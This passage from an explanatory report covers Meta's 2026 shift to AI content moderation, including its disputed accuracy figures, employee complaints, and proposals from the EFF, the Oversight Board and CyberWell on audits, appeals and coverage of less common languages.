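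In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Even critics accept that replacing reviewers has the benefit of sparing people from work that exposes them to horrific material, often for low pay.

By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. That plan is narrower than Hutchinson's headline suggests. Meta had also cut about 8,000 jobs that spring,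 a tenth of its workforce, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't show how many moderators left.

In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the change had been "a mess". According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said the AI often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. They also said that "skeleton teams" were trying to cope, some other teams had disappeared, and wrongful removals had become harder to reverse, even for users who knew someone at the company.

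Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. It added that users could appeal.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely used languages and 10 in others. If the AI makes 72 in the first group and 15 in the second, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the less common languages. Meta's average would mostly reflect the easy cases, so it could improve even while employees who deal with difficult cases mostly saw failures.

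The employees spoke about the cases that reached them, so their account isn't evidence of how common mistakes are overall. They also have reason to be critical, because colleagues have lost their jobs. Some of the problems they describe, such as slow corrections, may come from the staff cuts rather than the AI's decisions.

### What outsiders can check

In its statement about the 13% and 10% figures, Meta doesn't explain what counted as a mistake, who decided the right answers, or which languages and rules the tests covered. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the comparison. They also can't easily test a sample of Meta's removals, as researchers did with Bluesky's published labels, because the posts are gone.

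The Oversight Board has seen more of Meta's new system than most outsiders. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says that the Board has had "early, confidential access" to the system's introduction. This access helps the Board ask better questions, but no one else can check the answers because they are confidential.

The Board's co-chairs had already asked Meta in March to be more open. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They urge Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would also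 help settle the disagreement between Meta and its employees.

### Proposals from the EFF and the Oversight Board

The EFF accepts that companies will keep using AI to moderate posts. It also accepts that AI can spare moderators from distressing work and might become more precise over time. Its eight recommendations, published in July 2026, concern the conditions. EFF asks companies to:

- use automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them
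- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones
- let users appeal and explain the context, with a prompt decision by a person
- assess the effects of their moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards.

The EFF's last two recommendations are that governments avoid laws that require automated moderation, even indirectly, and that they not dictate design choices that favour or suppress particular views. NetzDG's short deadlines are such an indirect requirement if Gorwa and colleagues are right about their effect.

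As evidence of the danger, the EFF cites a leaked finding that Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong or that the filters deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, though the first is far more plausible. In that case the filters' precision would be 23%, which is very low, but the figure doesn't show what share of all Arabic posts they deleted.

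The first recommendation conflicts most directly with Meta's plan. If the new systems do make fewer mistakes than people, keeping human reviewers for routine decisions would mean more wrongful removals and more distress for the reviewers. The case for having people decide appeals is stronger, because an appeal often depends on information the software didn't have, such as who was speaking or why, and the same model is likely to repeat its mistake. Meta has promised that people will play a key role in appeals against the loss of an account, but it made no such promise for individual posts in its March announcement.

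The Oversight Board opened an inquiry in October 2026 to produce guidance for all companies that moderate with language models. It asked the public how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit the system. It also asked about appeals and about languages with little training data.

In its response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, agrees that language models could help platforms enforce their rules at scale and leave people more time for complex cases, but it worries about abuse that looks harmless out of context. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust and uses a juice box emoji to mean "Jews", because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently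 against accounts with many followers, which a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily fix.
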